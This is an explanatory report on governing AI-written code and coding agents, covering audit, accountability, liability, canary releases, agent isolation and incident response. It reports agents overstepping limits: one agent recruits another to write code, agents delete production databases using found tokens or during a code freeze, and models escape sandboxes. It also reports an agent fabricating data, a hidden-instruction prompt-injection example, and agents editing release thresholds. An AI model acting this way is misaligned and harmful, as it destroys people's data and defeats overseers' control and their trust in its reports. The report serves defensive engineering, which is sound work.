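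Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, before it expanded automatic approval. The company says it worked with Schellman to confirm that its process meets the requirements of SOC 2 and several other standards. Intercom labels each AI approval and records the comments, the decision, the test results and the merge. It believes an auditor should expect the same evidence whether a person or an AI approved the change.

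That is reasonable for showing that a change went through review, but less convincing for separation of duties, which is about who approves. If one engineer can both instruct the agent that writes the code and edit the approving agent's instructions, that engineer controls both steps. A company can prevent this by giving other people control of the approving agent's rules, as Rewind does with separate code owners.

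A company can therefore use AI approval under CC8.1 if it describes the process accurately and follows that description. Other obligations may be stricter. Meta, for example, excludes code covered by US financial-reporting law from automatic approval.

### Who owns a merged change

Audit records show what happened to a change, but someone also has to explain the change and fix it if it fails. The simplest rule, from GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* (2025), is that the developer who presses the merge button is accountable. The article was written before Copilot could approve anything.

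Holding whoever merged a change accountable for it works poorly when people seldom merge changes themselves. At Bashi, that rule would have made the technical lead accountable for almost everything. The lead's account made 317 of the 332 merges between 28 September and 16 October, but agents had carried out or set up at least 310 of those.

Intercom holds the engineer who ships a change accountable, even if AI approved it. It expects that engineer to watch the change go live and be ready to roll it back. This is more useful than recording a name in a log, because it makes someone responsible for acting while a fault is still easy to undo.

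The Linux kernel project places responsibility earlier, on whoever submits the code. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the work. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the kernel's licence and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An agent that finds a bug has to state what it couldn't build or test, and may never send the report itself.

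Many other projects have similar policies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. The 239 practitioners surveyed for the paper also wanted to know who would maintain the code after it was merged.

### Linux gives up on labels

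The Linux kernel's developers kept the rule about responsibility but dropped one about disclosure. An earlier version of the kernel documentation asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model. In July 2026, the developer Jeff Layton proposed removing this requirement because many people didn't comply and nobody had settled what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) replied that a separate kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of such tools. Another developer wrote on the kernel mailing list that "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful" and that the project should either enforce it or drop it.

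By September the tag contained only "LLM" instead of a model's name, as a developer's copy of the Linux kernel documentation shows. In October the developer Sasha Levin proposed removing the tag. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), but developers believed AI use was much more common. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in the same discussion that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. The current documentation doesn't mention the tag.

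Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but in the cover letter rather than the permanent changelog. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical post on a personal blog, objects that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code was the cause. That is a real loss, but the tag was already poor evidence. If 10% of commits carry the tag and many of the rest also involved AI, comparing the bugs in the two groups reveals little. Bashi had the same problem, with only 229 pull requests explicitly marked and another 428 unmarked ones from the account that agents nearly always used.

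LPAR also warns that unlabelled AI code could make the kernel's open-source licence unenforceable in the United States, where copyright doesn't protect AI-generated work and applicants for registration must identify the parts people wrote. The warning is probably overstated, since people wrote much of the kernel before coding agents existed. But a company that wants copyright in its own software has reason to record which parts its engineers wrote, and giving agents their own accounts would make that easier.

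### Answering for code nobody has read

People often answer for work they haven't inspected. A head chef is responsible for every dish that leaves the kitchen, including those the chef never tasted. We accept this because the chef hires the cooks, sets the recipes and can send a plate back. Similarly, an engineer can fairly answer for a change they haven't read if they have a say in how it is tested, enough time to examine anything that looks risky, and the power to refuse the merge.

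Many engineers don't have all of that. If managers expect 48 approvals a day, holding the approver responsible for every fault is mostly a way of choosing in advance whom to blame. The Linux rule is fairer in this respect, because contributors can usually limit what they submit to what they have time to review. It would be hard to apply at a company where agents merge thousands of changes a day.

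It helps to separate the duty to repair a fault from the blame for it. The engineer who gave the shop's agent the instruction "orders over £50 ship free" should help to fix the shipping charge, and can fairly be blamed for leaving out the discounts. But the engineer was unlikely to have foreseen the gift-card bug. If the change was approved automatically under the shop's policy, the engineer still has to help fix the bug, but the managers who wrote the policy should answer for the missing review.

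A company should also say what an approval means. At Bashi, one engineer's approval meant that the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. It is fair to hold the engineer to that, as long as nobody later treats the approval as a promise that they read every line.

### Who is liable in law

When software harms a customer, the law determines who pays, whatever a company's internal ownership rules say. According to Inside Privacy, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive now explicitly covers software and AI, and it makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't at fault. Customers can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount.

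Suppose a company sells a heating controller, and an update written by an AI agent makes it overheat and damage a customer's home. The customer wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The manufacturer could be liable even if three engineers had read the update, and it couldn't avoid liability on the grounds that an agent wrote it. Its contract with the agent's supplier would probably determine whether it could recover the money from that supplier. Most of the online shop's faults would fall under other laws, such as consumer law for a wrong shipping charge and data-protection law for leaked addresses.

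Records still matter in such a case. According to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, the directive gives claimants access to evidence and, in some circumstances, lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut those presumptions, and test results for the exact version the customer had would help more than a record of approval, because the dispute is about the product, not the reviewer's diligence.

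Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a recent correction to the text settled that date. Some countries may miss the deadline, as only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In those that do, a customer suing a private company would generally have to rely on the older national law until the new one passed.

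The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software products, already imposes reporting duties. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
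|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

Organisations that support open-source software have the same duty to the extent that they take part in developing a product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). TechTarget reports that manufacturers don't have to report routine bugs, or vulnerabilities that they patch before anyone exploits them. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026).

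The duty falls on the manufacturer whether a person or an agent wrote the flaw. If attackers exploited a missing permission check in the heating controller's app, the company would have three days to send regulators a full notification. To do that, it would need to find out which change introduced the flaw and which releases contained it. If no engineer had read that code before, someone would have to learn it during those three days.

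## Releasing changes gradually and limiting what agents can touch

Some faults will get past every test and reviewer. A company can still limit how many customers a fault reaches, how long it lasts, and what a coding agent could damage while working.

### Small releases and feature flags

A release with few changes is easier to repair. If the online shop's orders fall after a release of three changes, engineers have only three changes to check. If the release contained 300, finding the fault could take hours, and a rollback would also remove the 299 changes that worked.

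Honeycomb, the monitoring company where merges on the busiest days rose from about 30 to 74, releases every hour. Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* reports 12 to 14 releases on a typical workday, with one to three reverts. At June's weekday average of about 42 merges, each release would contain about three merges. A bad change seldom lasts more than an hour, because the next release soon follows.

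Every customer gets each hourly release, however, so the schedule limits how long a fault lasts but not how many people it affects. Feature flags can limit the number of people. The shop could put its new shipping rule behind one:

```python
def shipping_cost(basket, customer):
    if flag_on("new-shipping-rule", customer):
        return new_shipping_cost(basket)
    return old_shipping_cost(basket)
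```

The shop can turn the rule on for its own staff, then for a few customers. If someone notices a wrong charge, an engineer can switch the rule off in seconds without changing anything else in the release. Honeycomb suggests letting agents put their own changes behind flags, since the extra code now takes little effort to write.

Flags accumulate, though, and ten independent flags give 1,024 possible combinations. Nobody tests them all, so engineers need to delete each flag once its feature is established. Flags also don't suit every change. An upgrade to a shared library, for example, usually affects the whole program at once.

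A faulty flag can itself cause an outage. In May 2025 a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag in Google's cloud service, and customers had trouble creating virtual machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

### How a canary release finds a fault

Suppose a service gets a million requests an hour, and 1 in 1,000 normally fails. For a canary release, the company sends 1% of the requests, or 10,000 an hour, to the new version. A sound version would return about 10 errors an hour. If a fault raised the error rate to 1 in 200, the new version would return about 50.

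Luck can't plausibly explain that difference. If the company rolls back any release that reaches 25 errors in an hour, it will almost always catch the faulty version, and it will reject a sound one only about once in 20,000 releases. It could also decide after 12 minutes, when it would expect two errors from a sound version and ten from the faulty one. Rolling back at seven errors would then catch the fault 87% of the time and reject fewer than 1% of sound versions.

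The fault makes 40 extra requests an hour fail in the canary. In a full release it would have been 4,000.

The company has to count the canary's errors separately, because across the whole service errors rise only from 1,000 an hour to 1,040, which is within normal variation. Google's *Canarying Releases* also recommends comparing the two versions over the same period, because a difference between Sunday's errors and Monday's may only reflect how customers behave at weekends.

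Rare faults are much harder to catch. If a fault corrupts one request in a million, a 1% canary will encounter it about once in 100 hours:

| Share of requests in the canary | Average time to one corrupted request | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 hours | 12.5 days |
| 5% | 20 hours | 2.5 days |
| 10% | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| 100% | 1 hour | 3 hours |

Even then, the corrupted request may look like a success. After the full release, the fault would damage about 720 records in 30 days.

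Frequent releases make this worse because they leave less time for each canary. Google advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping ones make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. A company that gave each canary an hour could make at most 24 releases a day. If all 17,000 of Anthropic's merges on a weekday in early September had belonged to one service, each release would have contained about 700 changes. At a revert rate of 1.1%, roughly eight of those would be bad, and nearly every canary would fail. A company with that many changes has to divide its software into services it can release separately, or put most changes behind flags.

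### Faults that a canary misses

A canary can catch only faults that alter something the company measures. The shop's faults differ greatly in this respect:

| Fault in the new version | What happens to customers | What error monitoring shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discount code function crashes | Checkout fails | Errors rise within minutes |
| Old gift cards with spaces stop working | A few people can't use them | Little, unless the shop counts rejected cards |
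| Free shipping ignores discounts | Some people pay £4.95 too little | Nothing wrong, and orders may even rise |
| Order page lacks a permission check | Strangers can read their orders | Every page loads normally |
| Orders disappear after one year | They lose their records | Every deletion succeeds |

A small canary also does little to contain a data leak. Only 1% of visitors would get the faulty order page, but any of them could read every customer's orders, because both versions use the same database. If the shop assigned customers to the canary at random, an attacker would need about 100 accounts, on average, to get one into it. A rollback stops the leak but can't retrieve addresses already taken. Google notes that its analysis of canary risk doesn't cover incidents such as data leaks.

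Checking specific rules can help here. Clinton reports that Anthropic tests rules such as "user A can never read user B's data". The shop could have two test accounts continually try to open each other's orders on the canary, and roll back the release if either succeeds.

CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for food delivery, found other gaps. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen give the example of a change that accidentally deletes an endpoint, an address where other programs send requests. The new version then has no figures for that endpoint to compare with the old version's. In other cases, engineers changed a data format so that the old version couldn't read it. The old version then had more errors than the canary, even though the change had caused them. CloudKitchens now also tracks orders from start to finish, so it can see when they fail at any point.

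A canary also can't test code that no request reaches. In 2025 Google released new code for its cloud service one region at a time, and nothing went wrong because the faulty part never ran. Then on 12 June, according to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy change containing blank fields reached every region within seconds, triggered the faulty code and made programs crash repeatedly worldwide. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google believes a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, its test environment.

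### Rollback and backups

Before CloudKitchens had canaries, engineers identified bad releases and rolled them back by hand, which could take over an hour. Its first automatic system rolled back a release whenever any check failed, and unreliable measurements caused so many needless rollbacks that engineers became frustrated. Dauginis and Chen describe a replacement with three levels of checks. Proven checks trigger a rollback immediately, less certain ones alert an engineer, and new ones only record their results until the company knows how accurate they are.

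Since a rollback can't bring back deleted data, a new version that removes orders after one year should at first only hide them, then erase them 30 days later if nobody has complained. Engineers who want to replace a database column should add the new one first and keep the old one for a few weeks, because the previous version of the program may not run without it after a rollback.

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The company needs to limit these in advance, for example by capping how many emails a new version may send in its first hour.

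Backups are the last resort for lost data, and they help only if whatever destroyed the data can't destroy them too. The shop should keep them in a separate account for which no agent has a password or key, and set a retention period that even an administrator can't shorten. It should also practise restoring them. With nightly backups, the shop could still lose a day's orders. If it keeps backups for 14 days but takes 30 to notice that a fault is corrupting records, every backup it still has will contain some of the damage.

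### Honeycomb's growing number of incidents

Honeycomb averaged 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024. It had 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The company says incidents have grown about as fast as the number of changes, but they appear to have grown slightly faster in its figures. Second-quarter incidents were 2.9 times the 2024 level, while merges on peak days were about 2.5 times their early 2025 level and total merges about twice the 2025 level. Incidents also rose by two thirds between the two quarters, although merges were roughly flat after allowing for some unusual weeks. Each change may have become more likely to cause an incident, though two quarters is a short record.

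Honeycomb hasn't had what it calls a spectacular AI-caused failure, such as corrupted customer data, according to Fong-Jones and Murphey (2026), who work there. It credits defensive design, including barriers between components, reviews, hourly releases, flags and narrow permissions. This is encouraging, especially because they report that merges on peak days have stayed near 74 since April.

It is still unclear how much of this is due to the release controls. As of July, a person at Honeycomb approved every change, so reviewers may have stopped the worst ones. Honeycomb's results may therefore not hold for a company that releases hourly without human approval. Honeycomb also hasn't published figures on how severe its incidents were, and it says the growing number of incidents has strained the teams that handle them.

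### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" plan

Cloudflare had two large outages in late 2025. On 18 November its network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Both began with a configuration change, which alters a program's settings or data instead of its code. Cloudflare was already releasing new software gradually, first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, but configuration changes reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds.

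Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) sets out the company's response, named "Fail Small". The main change was to release configuration the same way as software. Each team defines the measurements that indicate success or failure, and the system rolls back automatically if a stage fails. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a tool that packages configuration changes and releases them in stages.

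The company also changed what its programs do when something fails. The November outage began when a program couldn't read a new data file for detecting bots. After the change, the program would keep using the last file that worked or, if it had none, let traffic through without the usual bot detection. Letting traffic through is sensible for a bot detector but would be dangerous for a permission check. If the shop's order page can't tell who a visitor is, it should refuse to show the order.

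During the outages, Cloudflare's own security systems also blocked engineers from using tools they needed for the repair. The company has since created emergency backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

Gradual release delays urgent fixes. The December change was meant to protect customers from attackers exploiting a newly found vulnerability, and a staged release would have left some of them exposed for longer. Cloudflare argues that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. It also has to choose which customers receive a change first and take the risk that it is faulty, and on Workers, its platform for running customers' code, it starts with those who don't pay.

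Cloudflare believes the completed work would have prevented both outages. That seems likely, since the company designed the work around those outages, but it hasn't yet published figures showing whether outages have become rarer or smaller. Cloudflare doesn't attribute either outage to a coding agent.

### Keeping agents away from production

Release controls limit the harm from code an agent has written. A company also has to limit what the agent can do directly, because a command takes effect without any pull request or canary. The main limits leave different risks:

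| Limit on the agent | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Merging or releasing its own change | Proposing a harmful change |
| Its own account | Acting with all of an engineer's rights | Misusing the rights it has |
| An isolated, temporary machine | Damaging laptops and live servers | Ruining the work on that machine |
| A list of allowed network addresses | Sending data anywhere else | Misusing an allowed address |
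| No access to production data | Reading or deleting customers' records | Writing code that does so after release |

The payments company Stripe combines most of these measures. Stripe's *Minions* reports that each week the company merges more than 1,300 pull requests written entirely by agents and reviewed by people. Each agent works on a separate cloud machine with no real customer data, no access to live services and no open connection to the internet. Because a mistake can damage only that machine, Stripe lets the agents run commands without asking permission.

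Anthropic's engineers also work on remote machines from which agents can reach only approved addresses. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, adds that the place where an agent runs "should never hold a credential worth stealing". In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a separate program adds the real password or key after a request has left the agent's machine. Clinton also recommends that a company that fears losing a database remove the delete action from its agents' tools. But an agent that can use an engineer's browser or command line may be able to delete things that way, so the company has to block those routes too.

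Instead of limiting what an agent can touch, a team can tell it what not to do or ask a person to approve each action. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the codebase contains hidden text telling the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" against this. It recommends letting the agent propose a fix but not merge it, and using the codebase's own rules to block the package.

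Approval prompts have the same weakness as long review queues. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts. The company then added an automatic mode that stops about 83% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task, but about 170 in every 1,000 such actions would still go ahead. An agent on a machine with no connection to the production database can't reach it at all, unless another route exists.

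### The agent that asked another agent for help

Anthropic found such a route by accident. It had built an agent to help when a live service fails. The agent could read production logs, post in the company's Slack chat and write new documents, but it couldn't change code. Clinton describes what happened in November 2025, when the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else.

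During an incident, the agent found the cause of the failure before the on-call engineer arrived. Without being told to, it then messaged another Claude agent on Slack, which could write code, and asked for a fix. The second agent wrote the fix and opened a pull request, which a person had to review before it could reach production.

Clinton wrote in August 2026 that the human review gate had caught the agent's request "as designed". The July account suggests that the reviewer then released the fix, so it seems the gate stopped the agents from acting alone but did not reject their work. The fix may well have been right, but the agent had bypassed a limit Anthropic thought it had set, using only permissions Anthropic had given it.

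Clinton concluded that a company should draw its boundary "around access and actions, not around a model's instructions" or beliefs about what the model can do. The agent's instructions and tools had stayed the same when the model was upgraded, but the old model had never behaved this way. The upgrade made earlier judgements about the agent's likely behaviour outdated, but a person's review was still needed because that requirement didn't depend on the model.

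An agent's access therefore includes whatever it can get other agents to do. At Anthropic, an agent with permission to post in Slack could also request code from other agents. So a company should list which agents can contact each other and consider their combined permissions. Anthropic still allows such requests, and they are now a regular part of its response to incidents, in channels where people can see them.

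Automatic approval could remove the human review that worked in this case. If a policy like Vercel's or Intercom's had classed the second agent's fix as low-risk, the fix could have merged with no person involved. Before introducing automatic approval, a company should check which agents it relies on human review to contain.

The logs may also be riskier than Anthropic assumed. Clinton classed them as trusted because they came from inside the company. But programs often log what customers type, and Veracode found that code written by models rarely protects logs against forged entries. An attacker could type instructions into the shop's discount-code box and hope that an agent reads them in an error log.

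### Evidence from before coding agents

Most of these controls are older than coding agents, and the case for them doesn't depend on who wrote the code. In Google's experience, new software or configuration triggers most incidents. Before CloudKitchens adopted canaries, well over 75% of its outages began with a bad release. The difference between 10 errors an hour and 50 is equally clear whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

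There is less evidence on how much harm the controls prevent. Dauginis and Chen report that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter, although the number of canary releases rose only 28%. Some of the blocked releases may have been sound, since the company was still working to reduce false alarms, and many of the others might have caused only minor trouble. A firmer estimate would require comparing them with similar releases that had no canary, and few companies would want to expose their customers to that risk.

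The older evidence also comes mostly from code that people wrote and reviewed. If companies review less, more code with missing permission checks or misread business rules will reach production, and canaries are worst at catching those errors. Agents may also be able to edit the release controls. An agent told to get a release out could raise the error limit from 25 to 60, and the faulty version in the example would then usually pass. Error limits, flag settings and release scripts therefore need a human code owner, as CI files do.

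Isolation has a longer record. Stripe built its separate machines for human engineers long before it had agents to run on them. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up well, but the parts it had built itself were more likely to fail. It has also seen Claude models escape from a restricted environment to finish a task. Before relying on a limit, a company could give an agent a harmless task it can complete only by getting past that limit, and see whether it succeeds. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

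## Responding when AI-written code or agents cause an incident

AI can cause an incident in two main ways. A company may release faulty code that an agent wrote, such as a broken order page for the online shop, or an agent may do damage directly, such as by deleting the shop's orders during a test. Engineers can usually stop faulty code by rolling back the release. Direct damage can happen without a release, so they have to cut off the agent's access and repair what it changed.

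Most of the well-documented incidents involve direct damage by an agent. A deletion is easy to trace to an agent, whereas companies seldom publish whether a person or an AI wrote the code that caused an outage.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform for building applications by describing them, deleted a production database during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed. The database belonged to SaaStr, which runs events for software founders. The agent then fabricated data, according to *When AI Code Hits Production*.

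Hall (2026) recounts in *AI code quality* that Replit acknowledged it hadn't separated development data from live data well enough. The data was restored, but the application could have been broken for customers in the meantime. Replit then separated the two databases by default and kept its agent away from live data during development. If an agent ignores another freeze, it should therefore damage only a test copy.

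PocketOS, a start-up whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental companies, lost its database on a Friday afternoon in late April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, but the volume contained live data. To delete it, the agent used a token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. The token had been created for managing web domains, and PocketOS hadn't realised it could also delete data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

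The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single request wiped the database and all the backups on the volume in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion of Crane's post. The post had 4.5 million views, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and recent backups stored elsewhere would have shortened the outage.

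### Amazon's disputed incidents

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the 13-hour outage by deciding to delete and recreate the system. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It called the event extremely limited, said no customers had asked about it, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

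Amazon had also told the newspaper that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, according to the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

Both accounts could be true. The permissions would explain why the deletion was possible, and the agent's choice would explain why it happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that isn't evidence that they are equally common. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells such tools to its customers, which makes stories about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome. Amazon now requires peer review for production access,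 which is sensible whoever was at fault.

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. On 5 March, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices and account details for about six hours, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). A briefing note for the 10 March meeting where Amazon discussed the failures listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

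Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the website's infrastructure, also wrote that a more senior engineer would have to approve any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Roytburg adds that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon disputes much of this, saying that the incidents were unrelated, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that it had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company updated its guidance but denies introducing new approval requirements, including the sign-off rule that a manager reportedly announced.

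If Amazon's account is right, a person acting on an AI tool's advice did the damage in the wiki incident, not faulty AI-written code or an agent acting directly.

| Incident | Missing safeguard | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separation of test data from live data | Separate databases by default |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Narrow permissions | Peer review for production access |
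| Amazon retail, March 2026 | A limit on how far one mistake could spread | Updated guidance; sign-off rule reported but denied |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A narrow token and separate backups | Railway helped restore the data |

### Why four in five companies blame AI

The October 2026 survey in which about four in five organisations linked outages to AI came from Undo, which sells debugging tools. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August. All worked at large US or UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases, so the result may not apply to smaller companies or simpler products.

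Stokel-Walker reports that 81% of respondents said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage "linked to its use of AI-coding tools" in the previous six months. That wording covers more than outages caused by AI-written code, and would include Amazon's wiki incident, for example.

The figure would be high even if AI-written code were no worse than human-written code. In Sonar's survey, respondents estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code. If a company has three incidents in six months, and each has a 42% chance of starting in code that AI helped to write, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them starts in such code.

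Many respondents may not know what caused their incidents, because senior leaders seldom investigate incidents themselves and few companies reliably label the changes that agents wrote. Undo also benefits if customers believe that AI-written code is hard to debug.

Other surveys show how much the results depend on wording. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) surveyed 500 US engineers and engineering leaders. It reports that 89% of organisations had had at least one "AI-related" production incident, but only one in four had suffered a complete outage directly caused by AI-generated code. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% reported more incidents once AI-generated code shipped. Qodo sells AI code review, and New Relic sells monitoring.

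A company can get better evidence from its own records by tracing every incident in a period to the change that caused it. If agents wrote 80% of its changes and 95% of those that caused incidents, it has reason to worry. If both figures are 80%, agents' changes are no more likely to cause an incident than people's.

### The danger of guessing

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and other online services failed for almost 24 hours. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and the following Monday customers of several large banks reported outages. Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News that a technology expert had suggested AI could be responsible. According to *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026), his theory was that AI programs that write and repair code set off a chain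 of changes that older systems can't keep up with.

The aviation agency blamed unstable legacy equipment. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026). Walker concludes in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) that the failures probably weren't connected.

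Microsoft's explanation changed over the following week. On 13 November it blamed an earlier upgrade to its network capacity. By 16 November it had traced the failure to a defect in a fix for its gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to its services. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) reports that the defect dated from July. Microsoft (2026) published a fuller report on 20 November. The defect made servers stop responding when maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak, a combination that would have been harmless without the defect.

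If Microsoft had accepted the popular theory that AI was to blame and switched off its coding agents, the defect would still have been there on the next busy afternoon. But Microsoft denied that AI was involved when it gave its first explanation, which was incomplete. Nothing published contradicts the denial, but a record of who or what wrote the July fix would be stronger evidence.

Amazon traced the large AWS outage of October 2025 to a timing fault in automated software that managed internet addresses. Hall similarly argues that blaming a language model would have distracted from that fault.

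### What to do during and after an incident

Suppose one of the online shop's agents is clearing out test data at 2 p.m. and deletes 5,000 real orders. The engineers should take these steps, with different people working on some of them at the same time:

1. Stop the agent and any other agents it started. Revoke every password and token it could have read, not only its own. Pause its machine instead of deleting it.
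2. Roll back any release involved. Pause merges and automatic approvals so that other agents don't change the system during the repair.
3. Save the agent's transcript and the logs from the database and cloud provider before anything deletes them.
4. Trace the damage to the task, the instructions, the files the agent read, the version of the model and any approvals.
5. Repair the data.
6. Write a report that asks which check should have caught the fault.

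PocketOS's agent did its damage in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. Revoking an agent's access is still worthwhile afterwards, because an agent that notices missing data may try to replace it, and invented records like those at SaaStr make it harder to tell what was lost.

A rollback works best when the faulty change is recent. In the Microsoft outage that Woodruff (2026) describes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, neither rollback nor feature flags helped because the change was months old. The system moved users from failed servers to working ones, which then failed too, and within two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed the servers that came back. When a rollback can't help, engineers may have to turn some requests away and let customers back gradually.

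The transcript is better evidence than anything the agent says afterwards. PocketOS's agent produced what Crane called a written confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the agent. A model can write a convincing but false explanation of its actions. The transcript shows which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, and the cloud provider's log can confirm when those commands took effect.

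Tracing a fault can also reveal others like it. If an agent left the permission check off the order page, it may have done the same on the returns and invoice pages. Engineers should search for other changes made with the same instructions or copied from the same example, and check them for the same fault before customers find it.

Suppose the shop's last backup before the orders were deleted was at 2 a.m. Restoring the whole database from it would erase everything customers had done in the 12 hours since. The engineers should instead load the backup onto a separate machine and copy back only the missing orders. Some of the 5,000 deleted orders will have been placed after 2 a.m. and won't be in the backup, but the payment company's records and the shop's confirmation emails should contain enough to rebuild most of them. If the incident had been a leak through the order page, there would be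 no data to restore. The engineers would search the access logs for accounts that had opened other people's orders, so the shop could tell the affected customers.

Microsoft's report is a good model because it separates the defect from the conditions that triggered it. It also helps show which checks might have caught the defect. The defect existed only in a configuration that the email service used, so tests on standard Windows couldn't have found it, but a heavy-load test of that configuration with some servers switched off might have.

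At the shop, a suitable check would be a database permission that prevents the agent from deleting live orders. "The agent should have been more careful" would be a poor answer because it doesn't identify a check. Engineers should test the permission by using the agent's credentials to attempt a deletion on a copy of the database. Giving the agent the same task again proves little. If it makes the mistake in one run out of ten, five runs in a row will go well 59% of the time.

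The company should also keep earlier drafts of the report. If someone removes a suspected cause, as reportedly happened at Amazon, readers can then see the change and ask the reason for it.

### When nobody on call has read the code

Engineering leaders surveyed by Undo said 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. That can only be a rough estimate, but the problem is real. When code fails outside working hours, the on-call engineer may be reading it for the first time while customers wait for a fix.

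During an incident, the quickest way to understand a recent change is normally to ask its author, who may know at once which line to suspect. If an agent wrote the change and nobody read it, the engineer responding to the incident has no one to ask and will struggle to check another agent's explanation.

Code written by people causes the same trouble when its author has left. Woodruff admits to once designing a needlessly complicated reporting system that failed during a customer's busiest week, after Woodruff had left. Code written by agents can lack an author to consult from the day it merges.

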